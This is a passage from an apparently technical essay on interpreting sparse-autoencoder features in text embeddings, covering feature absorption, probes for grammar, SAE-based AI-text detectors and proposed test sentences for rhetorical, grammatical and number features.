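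The "There is" feature is not limited to that exact phrase. One of its three published sentences is "What else is there?" and another begins "There has to be". The feature may track the grammatical construction used to say that something exists. If so, it should be inactive on "He left it there", which uses "there" without that construction. If it tracks the idea of existence, it should also be active on "A better way exists".

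The "not…, but…" form can serve two purposes. "The problem is not money but time" denies one thing and asserts another, which matches Lee's label for the feature. "The soup was not hot, but it was good" concedes a fault. A feature for the wording should be active on both sentences, while a feature for corrections should be active on the first and on "Time is the problem, rather than money".

"Quotations and Citations" looks more like a feature for a sentence's purpose, because its two published sentences share almost no words. One is "According to Mahatma Gandhi:" and the other says that a medieval chronicle "described the situation as follows:", but both end in a colon. "The recipe needs three things:" would test whether a colon is enough to activate the feature, and a quotation in the middle of a sentence, without a colon, would test whether one is necessary.

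The critique feature has the least fixed wording. Its top three abstracts concern string theory, star clusters and dark matter, and its label score is above 0.99. But two of the three titles contain the word "no", and the third begins with "Ruling Out". The feature could track negative results or negation in general, and a test on only six abstracts is unlikely to distinguish these from refutation. An abstract can use negation without refuting anything, as when it reports "no background noise" in a new instrument, or refute a theory without negation by saying that new data "contradict" it.

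### Is "Ajax" really polysemantic?

Shin and Kim describe the Ajax feature as polysemantic, which is true if we judge it by subject, since its three sentences are about a football club, a warship and a Greek hero. But the label "the name Ajax" fits all three, and under that label the feature has one meaning. A feature active on both cooking and memory allocation in C++, a pair Lee used to illustrate superposition, would be a clearer case of polysemanticity because no short label would cover both.

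A name feature can also represent the three sentences efficiently. E5 could represent the club with the features for "Ajax" and football, and the ship with the features for "Ajax" and warships, so the dictionary needs no separate entry for each combination. A reader can tell from the football feature which Ajax the sentence is about, so the Ajax feature looks ambiguous only on its own.

The test for the Ramones feature also works here. If this feature represents the name "Ajax", it should be active on a sentence about Ajax cleaning powder and inactive on one that calls the club only "the Amsterdam side".

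The distinction matters for any count of polysemantic features. Shin and Kim's labeling model had to label features without a common thread "noise" or "polysemantic". A model that looks for shared subjects could miss a thread such as a shared name. Features for names and words would then inflate the number of features that appear to have no common thread.

### A word or a concession?

Nearly every sentence that opens with "Despite" also concedes something, so the sentences that activate Lee's "Despite" feature most strongly cannot show whether it tracks the word, its position or its function. Testing the feature on the five sentences below could distinguish these possibilities. Each column shows the expected result if the feature tracked the property at the top.

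| Test sentence | The word "despite" | Any concessive word | Concession itself | An opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Despite the rain, the match went ahead." | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| "'Despite' has seven letters." | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| "Although it rained, the match went ahead." | Inactive | Active | Active | Active |
| "It rained all day, and the match went ahead." | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
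| "Because of the rain, they called off the match." | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

If the feature is active on only the first two sentences, it detects a word, and a text search could replace it. If it is also active on the "although" sentence, it covers a group of words with a similar use. The fourth sentence is the hardest because it has no concessive word, and a reader has to know that rain often stops a match. If the feature is active there, the embedding reflects something about how the two halves of the sentence relate. If the feature is active on the "because" sentence, it may have nothing to do with contrast. Moving the phrase to the end ("The match went ahead despite the rain") would show whether position matters.

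The fourth sentence needs its own control. *Mining Discourse Markers for Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning* (2019) examined words and phrases that link one sentence to the next. Shallow word cues were often enough to guess the link, and the guesses relied on cues in each sentence separately rather than on how the two fit together. A feature might likewise respond to "rained" and "went ahead" without representing any contrast between them. "The match went ahead, and afterwards it rained all day" has the same cues but no concession, so a concession feature should be inactive on it.

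No published study seems to have run this test on a feature from a text embedding. The closest design is in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), which compares token-level features on pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, where one follows a grammar rule and the other breaks it. The same method would work on pairs with and without a concession. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, proposes a related experiment on longer texts. It would independently vary continuity of meaning, word repetition and abrupt changes of discourse to test whether features capture discourse or only recurring vocabulary.

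Translation can also help show whether a feature responds to a function or to a particular word. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for token-level features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its answer. One was active on whatever introduced the answer: "is" in English, "ist" in German, "es" in Spanish and a colon in Chinese. This is good evidence that the feature responds to a function, since the Chinese text shares no word with the others. Several other features were active on the full stop or colon before the answer, which is weaker evidence because languages share punctuation.

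One could test a multilingual embedding's "Despite" feature on French sentences that open with "Malgré". Contra is a poor model for this test because its training text was mostly English, so the feature might stay inactive only because the model handles French poorly.

### Why a feature for S misses "short"

A feature can also be inactive on sentences that fit its label perfectly. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this problem with first letters, where anyone can check the right answer. They used Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and an existing collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each. The experiment had three steps:

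1. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, as in "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the model's internal vector for the new word.
2. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the vector whether the word starts with that letter. The probe shows that the information is present and gives a direction for it.
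3. They found the SAE feature most similar to the probe and measured how well it identified the letter by itself.

No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features that were usually right when active but missed many words. SAEs with many active features had the opposite problem.

One feature seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though both the probe and the model got its first letter right. Instead, a feature for "short" in its various spellings, such as "SHORT", was active.

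The "short" feature carried the missing information about the letter. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the value for the S feature. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the S feature usually was on the words that activated it, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the vector. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" feature to zero, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. This effect disappeared when they removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed along the probe before zeroing it.

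This is called feature absorption, because the specific feature has taken over one of the general feature's cases. Chanin and colleagues also found ordinary feature splitting in one SAE, which had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. Each has a clear label, and together they cover the same words as a single L feature. Lee's feature for sentences that start with L might be only the capital half of such a pair, since nearly all sentences start with a capital. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the label "starts with S" doesn't show that "short" is an exception.

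### How sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose "starts with S" has the direction f₁ and "short" has the direction f₂, at right angles to each other and both of length one. A typical S word has the vector f₁, and the word "short" has f₁ + f₂. An SAE could represent "short" in either of two ways:

| | S feature | "Short" feature | L1 penalty (before λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | Direction f₁, activation 1 | Direction f₂, activation 1 | 2 |
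| Full absorption | Direction f₁, activation 0 | Direction f₁ + f₂, activation 1 | 1 |

Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but absorption halves the penalty. Other S words are unaffected, because the S feature is still active on them.

Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption δ between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Let p be the share of inputs that are the word "short" and q the share that are other S words. The average penalty from the two features is then:

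p(2 − δ) + q

Increasing δ lowers the penalty by p times the increase and keeps the reconstruction perfect, so training favors full absorption whenever the specific case occurs at all.

The proof assumes that the absorbing direction can grow longer, which many SAEs do not allow. If every direction must have length one, the "short" feature needs an activation of √2 to produce f₁ + f₂. Full absorption still lowers the penalty for "short", but from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

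Small experiments with artificial data agree with the proof. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Even when 5% of the specific feature's appearances were without the general one, the SAE's general feature still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

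Top-k SAEs have no L1 penalty, but their training still favors absorption, because leaving out the general feature frees one of the k places for another feature, which lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues saw clear absorption in an artificial example with a batch top-k SAE and also found it in top-k SAEs trained on a Llama model.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It became more common as dictionaries grew and as the number of active features fell. The measured rate is probably too low, because a case counts only if the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over.

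Later designs change what an SAE can learn, and their developers use the same first-letter test to check for absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) has the SAE learn a hierarchy of features, which addresses the cause directly because absorption arises when one feature implies another. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lets a feature cover several directions instead of one, so a single feature for S words could in principle also represent differences between those words. The paper also extends the test from letters to families of related concepts, which is more relevant to topics and rhetoric. The text-embedding dictionaries in Lee's gallery and in the studies by O'Neill and colleagues and by Shin and Kim use neither design.

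### Absorption in sentence features

The argument for absorption requires only that one feature implies another and that training rewards sparsity, so it can apply to sentence embeddings as well as tokens. The SAEs are also similarly sparse. The one in the "short" example had 59 of about 16,000 features active, or roughly 0.4%, compared with 0.26% for Shin and Kim's.

First letters should cause less absorption in sentences than in words. The word "London" always starts with L, but a sentence about London can start with any letter, so a London feature doesn't imply the letter. A feature for a sentence's opening word does imply it, so if Lee's dictionary has a feature for sentences that start with D, the "Despite" feature could absorb it, leaving the D feature inactive on sentences that start with "Despite".

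Absorption would also complicate the "Despite" test. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for concession and a specific one for an opening "Despite". Every ordinary sentence that opens with "Despite" is a concession, so the specific feature may replace the general one on these sentences. The general feature would then be active on "Although it rained" but not on "Despite the rain", and a labeler might call it "sentences with although". The "Despite" feature would be active only for that word, but its direction would also include concession.

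If adding the "Despite" feature's direction to the embedding of a plain sentence made Lee's decoder write a concession with "although", the direction would represent more than the word, even though the feature's activations alone make it look like a word detector. Finding that no single feature tracks concession would therefore not show that the embedding lacks it.

A probe offers a more systematic check. One could train a classifier to recognize concessions from whole embeddings, then look for sentences that it gets right but the concession feature misses. Chanin and colleagues confirmed absorption by observing the model's answers, which is impossible for a search embedding that produces no text. But they also suggest a method that needs only the vectors. For an embedding x, a probe direction p and another feature with direction d and activation a, it calculates:

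share = a(d·p) / (x·p)

The result is the share of the embedding's concession component that comes from the other feature. If the general feature is inactive in a sentence and the "Despite" feature has a large share, that would indicate absorption. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for rhetorical features of text embeddings.

There is some direct evidence that SAEs recover features of this kind imperfectly from sentence embeddings. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained SAEs on sentence vectors from embedding models and language models, and compared the features with known combinations of a word and a position, such as "actor" as the subject or "see" as the verb. An opening "Despite" is a similar combination. For each combination, the paper measured how likely a feature was to be more active on a sentence with it than on one without it. As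 expected, top-k SAEs scored lower than SAEs trained with the correct answers, and absorption is only one possible reason for the gap.

### Wordy introductions and assertive claims

Researchers have also used SAE features to find out which habits of wording distinguish language models from human writers. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, took token-level features from Gemma 2 2B, added up each one over a text and trained a classifier to tell human from machine writing. The classifier did better with these features than with the model's averaged token vectors. The most widely useful features included ones that the researchers associated with these habits:

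- excessive complexity
- assertive claims
- wordy introductions
- repetition
- formality

These features worked well for recent models such as GPT-3.5 and its successors, particularly in texts about finance and medicine. They worked less well on student essays and restaurant reviews, where the models imitated people more closely. For some older models, the two most general features did worse than chance.

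The feature labels are less certain than the detection results. Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features, links the "excessive complexity" feature to tokens in mathematical expressions and the "assertive claims" feature to keywords on diabetes. Kuznetsov and colleagues consider Neuronpedia's labels too narrow. They chose their own after reading texts with extreme activations and having GPT-4o describe what changed when they raised a feature during text generation.

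Both sets of labels could be partly right, since a feature can activate on one kind of text while its direction has a different effect on the output. But the researchers did not score their labels on new texts, and some are hard to believe. For example, a feature could track "hallucinated facts" in Wikipedia-style articles only if Gemma recognized which facts are false. It could track a suspiciously confident style without that knowledge. Adding up activations also favors long texts, which could make a feature seem to track wordiness or repetition.

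### A detector built from labeled features

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, first checked their feature labels. A language model wrote each label from texts at different levels of activation, then used it to predict the feature's activation levels on 50 documents. The researchers kept only features whose predicted levels had a correlation above 0.7 with the true levels. The detector adds up the weighted activations of these features, so a user can see which ones led to a verdict.

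On new kinds of text, the best version had an F1 score of 92 out of 100. A version of Gemma trained directly as a detector scored 75, and a classifier based on grammar, punctuation and common words scored 72. On text similar to the training data, the directly trained Gemma scored 98 and the best version scored 91.

For peer reviews of research papers, the researchers trained one detector on reviews written by GPT-4o and another on reviews by Llama 3.1 70B. These detectors relied largely on single words and formatting. The table shows how many documents activated some of the most important features.

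| Feature label (shortened) | AI reviewer | Human documents | AI documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | GPT-4o | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" to express an opinion | Llama | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| "See" to direct the reader elsewhere | Llama | 42,744 | 755 |
| The word "potential" | GPT-4o | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
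| Double colons after a bold heading | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |

"Seems", "potentially" and "may not" all serve the same function of making a claim more cautious. But "seems" pointed towards a human reviewer, "potentially" towards GPT-4o and "may not" towards Llama. A single feature for hedging would have mixed these opposite signals, so the specific hedge was more informative than hedging in general.

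The label for the "seems" feature changed from describing a function to naming specific words. In the original SAE, the label was about words of "hesitation or uncertainty", including "appear". After the researchers trained Gemma and the SAE further for detection, the label for the same dictionary entry mentioned only "seem" and "seems". The extra training may have narrowed the feature, or the labeling model may have described much the same behavior differently.

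A few features cover several phrases that serve the same purpose. On general text, one was active on "In short", "conclusion" and "Ultimately", which all introduce a summary, and it pointed towards AI authorship. In the peer reviews, another was active on "I believe" and "I would say" and pointed towards a human author. These are closer to rhetorical features than the features for "potential" or "thorough" are, although a short list of phrases might still reproduce them.

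Dugan and colleagues tested the labels by having Google's Gemini rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. If a label is accurate, removing what it describes should change the detector's output by about as much as the feature had contributed. The correlation between the change and the contribution was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews but 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. One reason may be that some rewrites also changed other features. In one general-text detector, before the researchers removed poorly labeled features, rewriting changed the other features nearly as much as the intended one (0.22 against 0.25 on a common scale).

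They also checked some labels by turning them into exact search patterns. About half of these labels described their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A search pattern can show that a label for a word is too broad, but it cannot test a label such as "concession", which has no fixed wording.

Rewriting sentences can show whether a feature represents the word "Despite" or concession in general. Gemini could replace "Despite the rain" with "Although it rained" in thousands of sentences without changing anything else. A feature for the word should then become inactive, while a feature for concession should barely change. The detector features all come from single tokens, so the same rewrites would also have to be run through an embedding model to test whether the distinction survives in a vector for the whole sentence.

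## Grammar and layout features: modal verbs, questions and bulleted lists

A grammar feature should depend on how a text's words fit together, and a layout feature on how the text is arranged on the page, whereas a wording feature depends on which words the text contains. Grammar and layout features are less useful to a search model than to a model that writes text. A search model should place "How does a valve work?" close to a passage that explains valves, so it may even learn to ignore the difference between questions and statements.

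Lee's gallery includes features for the modal verbs "can" and "could", strings of adjectives separated by commas, first-person quotations and bulleted items. He also used a feature for interrogative sentence structure in one of his edits. Some of these features depend on grammar much more than others.

### From a word list to a sentence pattern

A text search for "can" and "could" would find nearly every sentence on which the modal-verb feature should be active. Its main false matches would be sentences that use "can" as a noun. If the feature is active on "He can swim" but not on "She opened a can of paint", the embedding distinguishes the verb from the noun. If the feature is also active on "He is able to swim", it represents ability and not just the modal verb.

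A feature for strings of adjectives has to combine punctuation with word class, because no word list would find them all and a search for commas would also return "eggs, flour, milk". Lee's one example, "vibrant, brilliant, imaginative", also consists of words of praise, so the feature may partly track tone. If so, it should activate less strongly on "a cold, grey, empty room". If it tracks lists of any kind, it should activate on "She sings, paints, teaches".

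The label "First-person narrative quotes" combines three properties: quotation marks, the word "I" and storytelling. Lee published an edit with a related feature, "Quotation followed by commentary", but none with this one. In the edited output, the first two sentences are in quotation marks, and the next sentence is "I am increasingly passionate about machine learning and creative thinking." That sentence adds to the quotation but doesn't comment on it, so the edit reproduced the punctuation better than the relationship the label describes.

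### A label that missed the bullet

GPT-4 labeled one feature "Starts with special character". Lee inspected the sentences and found that the character was a dash followed by a space, which he interpreted as the start of a bulleted item. GPT-4's label is accurate but too broad, like the "railways" label for steam locomotives, because it also fits sentences that open with a hash or a bracket. It also doesn't mention lists, so someone who searched the labels for "bullet" or "list" would not find the feature.

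Lee's own interpretation could be too narrow or too broad as well. Some books open a line of dialogue with a dash, and many lists use asterisks or numbers. Three short texts would help to separate the possibilities:

- "- Two ripe tomatoes" is a list item with a dash.
- "* Two ripe tomatoes" is a list item with an asterisk.
- "- Where have you been?" is dialogue with a dash.

A feature for the dash should be active on the first and third texts, a feature for list items on the first and second, and a feature for special characters on all three. Removing the dash from the first text would show whether the clipped phrasing of a list item is enough to activate the list-item feature.

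### What splitting and cleaning remove

Lee could find a bullet feature only because his text preparation kept the dashes. He split his corpus into sentences with NLTK, a standard language toolkit that finds sentence breaks mainly by end punctuation. List items often lack end punctuation, so NLTK can leave a whole list as one "sentence" that starts with a dash. The feature may therefore mark whole lists as well as single items.

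Splitting text into sentences also breaks up patterns that span several sentences. In a three-sentence quotation, the first sentence has the opening quotation mark and the third has the closing one, so the middle sentence looks like ordinary narration. A dictionary trained on single sentences will generally have no feature for a paragraph break or for a question followed by its answer, even if the embedding model can represent them.

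Shin and Kim used NLTK too, then applied their five-word minimum. A longer list item would pass this filter, but bullets are asterisks in Wikipedia's markup, and they removed leftover markup. Their SAE's training text probably contained very few bullets. It also contained few questions, because encyclopedia articles seldom contain them and the filter removes short ones such as "Who knew?".

The filter seems to have counted punctuation marks as words. Four of the sentences Shin and Kim published, including "What else is there?" and "According to Mahatma Gandhi:", have only four words, or five if the final mark counts. Such a filter would keep "The bridge reopened yesterday." but remove the heading "Later life and death", which also has four words but no final mark. It would therefore remove headings and list items more often than ordinary sentences of the same length.

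The only published feature in the grammar category marks the number 21, which has little to do with sentence structure. The published examples therefore provide almost no evidence about whether E5 represents grammar. Training two SAEs on the same embedding model, one with headings and lists in the corpus and one with them removed, would show how much removing them affects the features.

### Turning a statement into a question

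The best evidence that one of Lee's features carries grammatical form comes from his edit of a heading from his essay. The heading stated that interventions in latent space enable "precise and coherent semantic edits to text". When Lee added the direction of the feature "Interrogative sentence structure", the output began "Insights into how can we make precise changes" and ended with a question mark.

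Besides the question mark, the output gained the word "how" and put "can" before "we", as an English question does. It was still about text and latent space. The new wording may not mean that the direction represents more than the question mark. The decoder has learned from ordinary text that question marks appear with this kind of wording, so a direction for the mark alone might have been enough to produce it.

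The edit was also less clean than Lee suggests. The output is not quite grammatical, and it omits the heading's claim that the edits "compose naturally".

Lee's question feature might also partly represent technical discussion. Jiang and colleagues looked for token-level features that often occur together in the Pile, the collection from which Lee's corpus comes. Features for question-and-answer text often occurred with features for software, in texts that resembled discussions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Lee's edit could not test for this because his heading was already technical. Applying the edit to "The soup was cold" could test for it. If the feature represents only questions, the result should be "Was the soup cold?" and not a question about software.

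Only one example has been published, which is too few to show how often the edit works. A better test would apply the edit to 1,000 statements on varied subjects, count how many become questions with the same content, and compare the result with a simple difference-of-averages baseline.

### What probes can read

Researchers looked for grammar in sentence embeddings long before they used SAEs, mostly with probes. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained probes for ten properties on sentences from books. The properties included the number of words, the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, and the depth of the parse tree, which measures how deeply phrases are nested.

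The probe could easily identify tense and number, even from very simple embeddings. It identified the tense in 89% of sentences and the subject's number in 82% from an average of word vectors, which ignores word order. A network with random weights, applied to the same word vectors, reached 89% and 86%. Tree depth was harder to identify, at 37% for the average and 52% for a network trained to translate English into German. Always choosing the most common depth would score 18%.

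A probe could get these high scores for tense from the overall mix of tenses in a sentence, even if the embedding did not represent which verb is the main one. In 95% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar doubt about newer work on language models, noting that it is unclear whether syntax probes detect abstract structure or rely on statistical shortcuts.

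In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) used most of the same tasks on newer models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes a row for always choosing the most common answer. "Main phrases" means the sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree.

| Embedding | Length | Tree depth | Main phrases | Tense | Subject number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
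| Most common answer | 20 | 18 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 59 | 35 | 66 | 84 | 78 |
| Averaged RoBERTa vectors | 82 | 43 | 75 | 88 | 86 |
| SimCSE | 59 | 29 | 57 | 87 | 82 |
| SBERT | 60 | 30 | 63 | 87 | 79 |

SimCSE and SBERT are sentence embedding models, trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Both do worse than averaged GloVe vectors on tree depth, even though GloVe gives each word the same vector in every sentence. SimCSE was built by further training RoBERTa, a general language model. Compared with averaged RoBERTa vectors, it scores 14 points lower on tree depth and 23 points lower on length, but only one point lower on tense. This suggests that training for similarity removes information about structure, though differences in how the two models combine token vectors may also contribute.

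More recent embeddings still carry some information about structure. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) uses probes on embeddings from models of up to 4 billion parameters to estimate how many separate propositions a sentence contains. For example, "The valve, which Ana repaired, leaks" contains two. The probes systematically undercounted in long sentences. For the longest quarter of sentences, which contained 8.1 propositions on average, the estimates were 0.7 to 1.0 too low, and the largest model had the largest bias.

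### Tense barely moves the vector

A search engine compares whole embeddings, so a property can be easy for a probe to read and still have almost no effect on search results. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with English sentences and their Greek translations. Two translation experts wrote a second version of each translation with one deliberate error. The researchers then checked whether the English sentence was closer to the correct translation than to the one with the error, a test that guessing would pass half the time.

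The table shows the range across five multilingual embedding models. The right-hand column shows how much higher, on average, the cosine similarity was for the correct translation than for the wrong one.

| Error in the translation | Correct translation closer | Average difference in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 93–99% | 0.019 to 0.113 |
| Wrong modality, such as "must" for "can" | 79–96% | 0.006 to 0.027 |
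| Roles reversed, as in "the dog bit Ana" and "Ana bit the dog" | 69–88% | 0.004 to 0.028 |
| Wrong tense or aspect | 47–71% | 0.0005 to 0.006 |
| Wrong pronoun or referent | 40–61% | −0.0001 to 0.002 |

Changing the modality had 4 to 13 times as much effect as changing the tense or aspect, depending on the model. A feature in a search model could therefore plausibly represent modal verbs, since they affect what a sentence claims. The tense errors were detectable, as a model built to judge translation quality rated the correct version higher in 83% of cases, more than any of the embedding models did.

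These results fit the high probe scores for tense. The probe can use only the direction that separates past from present, while cosine similarity combines every difference between the two vectors. But the comparison is loose because the studies used different embedding models, and the Greek errors included changes in aspect, such as whether an action was completed.

### Grammar features inside language models

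SAEs find grammatical features in the token vectors of language models. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each phenomenon, they compared 50 sentences that contained it with 50 edited versions that didn't, looking for features that switched on when it was present and off when it was absent. For the English syntax features they selected, adding the phenomenon switched the feature on in 79% of cases, and removing it switched the feature off in 87%.

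These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers used the same pairs to choose the features. Some edits also changed more than the intended property. One example changes "I like these books" to "I like these book", which makes the noun singular but also makes the sentence ungrammatical. A feature that responds to correct grammar could therefore pass this test and be mistaken for one that responds to plurals.

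Jing and colleagues then amplified features during text generation and had GPT-4o judge the results. Amplifying features for linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", made these verbs more prominent in 52% of trials, compared with 24% for randomly chosen features. For the past tense, the figures were 12% and 4%, or six successes against two in 50 trials each, a difference that could easily be chance. Setting features to zero had even less effect relative to the random ones. The researchers suggest that several features control the same phenomenon, so the others compensate when one is missing.

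Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied subject-verb agreement more closely. After "the men in the park", for example, a model should continue with "are", not "is". They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found features for plural nouns, plural subjects and upcoming plural verbs. When they removed these features from the vector of a plural subject, the model switched to singular verbs. Altering some other features that also marked plural nouns did not affect the verb, so a feature can have an accurate grammatical label without affecting the grammar of the output.

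Features for the singular worked less well. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks the plural and represents the singular by the absence of that mark. They found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Text embeddings may represent sentence types the same way. Most sentences in a corpus are statements, so the SAE's constant offset can represent the statement form, and the dictionary then needs a feature for questions but not for statements.

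It is uncertain how much of this grammar reaches a text embedding. Jing and colleagues found past tense and plural nouns among the most prominent features in Llama's first three layers, the reversed word order of questions in the next six, and questions themselves in the eight after that. The last layers mostly handled meaning and rhetoric. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) partly confirms that syntax comes before meaning. Embedding models usually take their vector from the last layer, where grammar may be less prominent.

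The evidence is mixed on whether languages share these features. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) trained SAEs on two multilingual models and argues that they do. Jing and colleagues found less overlap between Chinese and English for word forms and syntax than for meaning. Chinese verbs do not change form for tense, which may explain part of the difference.

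### Why a readable property may have no feature

An SAE may not find a property that a probe detects, although probe results are sometimes taken as a sign of what it should find. A probe is trained to detect a chosen property, while an SAE learns whichever features help most to reconstruct the embeddings.

For a linear probe with direction w, the score for an embedding x is w·x. Write r for the part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct and b for its constant offset. The score is then:

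w·x = a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + … + w·b + w·r

If the probe succeeds because one feature contributes nearly all of this sum, the probe's label may well fit that feature. But many small contributions can add up to the same score. A probe for the past tense might use small contributions from features for biographies, battles and obituaries, though none of these represents tense. It might also use r, which has no features. Conneau and colleagues' probes were small neural networks, so they could also combine parts of the embedding in ways that no single direction captures.

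A property can also be too weak to get its own feature. Suppose past-tense sentences lie 0.02 to one side of the average along some direction, present-tense sentences lie 0.02 to the other side, and everything else varies this value by only about 0.004. A probe could identify the tense almost every time, but a tense feature would reduce the squared reconstruction error by at most 0.02², or 0.0004, per sentence. A topic feature with an activation of 0.1 reduces it by 0.01, which is 25 times as much. A top-k SAE with k = 32 leaves tense out if 32 other features contribute more than 0.02 each. Under an L1 penalty, any property with a strength below λ/2 gets an activation of zero. Tense errors barely change cosine similarity, which suggests that tense could be this weak.

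The number of coordinates that encode a property doesn't show how many features it needs, because a single direction can combine any number of coordinates. In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025), a classifier identified tense from BERT embeddings with 99.75% accuracy, and 11 coordinates were enough to reach 95% of that level. One feature might still capture tense if its direction combines those coordinates.

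A successful probe also does not show that a model uses the property. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 language models and found that the syntax that probes could read did not predict the models' scores on tests of specific grammar rules.

Jing and colleagues' sentence pairs could be used to compare probes and features in text embeddings directly. One could embed both versions of each sentence, train a probe to tell them apart, and check whether any single feature separates new pairs nearly as well. If the probe succeeds but no single feature does, the embedding contains the property but no single feature in the dictionary represents it.

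## Number and date features

Several published features respond to particular numbers, even though numbers make up a small part of most sentences. Lee's gallery lists features for explicit mentions of the number "two", the presence of 12 or 13, and ordered number sequences. Shin and Kim found a feature they call "Reference to Number 21". Its two published example sentences are "His uniform number was 21." and "There were 21 fatalities."

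A number in a text can carry four kinds of information:

- a digit string, here the characters "21"
- a quantity, which is the same in "21" and "twenty-one"
- a role, such as a date, a score or a count
- an order, as when chapter 21 follows chapter 20

In one sentence, 21 is a shirt number, which only identifies a player, and in the other it is a death toll, which counts people, so the feature is probably not tied to one role. Both sentences write the number in digits, so they don't show whether the feature represents the string or the quantity. The label doesn't show this either, because GPT-4o mini wrote it from about ten top sentences and was given none on which the feature was inactive.

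### Telling "21" from twenty-one

No published study seems to have distinguished between these possibilities for a feature of a text embedding. The sentences below are a proposed test. Each column shows the expected result if the feature tracked the property in its heading.

| Test sentence | The digits "21" | Exactly 21 of something | Roughly 21 of something | A death toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
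| "There were 21 fatalities." | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| "There were twenty-one fatalities." | Inactive | Active | Active | Active |
| "There were 20 fatalities." | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Active |
| "There were 210 fatalities." | Perhaps active | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| "The password ends in 21." | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The "210" sentence tests whether shared digits are enough to activate the feature. The result also depends on how the model splits text into tokens, because if "210" is a single token, the "21" inside it has no token of its own.

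Testing Lee's other number features requires different sentences. "Both doors were open" refers to two doors without using the word "two", so a feature for the word should be inactive on it. A feature for ordered sequences could be tested on "1, 2, 3, 4" and "3, 1, 4, 2". If it is equally active on both, it represents a list of numbers in any order. If it is more active on the first and also active on "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", it represents order more generally.

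### Why 12 and 13 might share a feature

The numbers 12 and 13 are close in value and appear in similar contexts, such as children's ages and days of the month. Either similarity could lead an embedding model to place sentences with 12 near sentences with 13, and a single feature could then cover both.

Changing the context would help separate the two explanations. If the feature reflects the number's value, it should be about as active on "The crate weighs 12 kilograms" as on "The boy is 12", and 11 and 14 might activate it weakly. If it reflects childhood contexts, it should be much less active on the crate sentence and perhaps active on "The boy has just started seventh grade".

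If nearness in value were the cause, the rest of the dictionary would probably have features for other neighboring numbers, such as 14 and 15. Shared contexts could also group numbers that are far apart, such as 24 and 7 in "24/7".

Lee's decoder could also test the feature's direction. If that direction were added to the embedding of "The shop sold 40 lamps", the decoder might produce a sentence about 12 lamps, 13 lamps or a shop for teenagers. Lee's essay includes no edits with a number feature.

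### What a separate feature for each number loses

If a dictionary has one feature per number, with all directions at right angles and every activation either 0 or 1, the squared distance between any two numbers is 1 + 1 = 2. The number 12 is then as far from 13 as it is from 1,000, so the code identifies numbers but does not encode their size. It also needs a separate feature for every number, including ones like 4,817 that a corpus may mention only once.

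Overlapping features represent closeness between numbers better. Suppose each number activates its own feature at 1 and the features for its two neighbors at ½. The squared distance from 12 is then 1 for 13, 2.5 for 14, and 3 for both 15 and 1,000, so this code only captures which numbers are close neighbors.

An SAE could also use one feature whose activation grows with the size of the number. A labeler who read only the sentences that activate it most would probably call it "large numbers", and its activation on small numbers might be too low to be among the top k.

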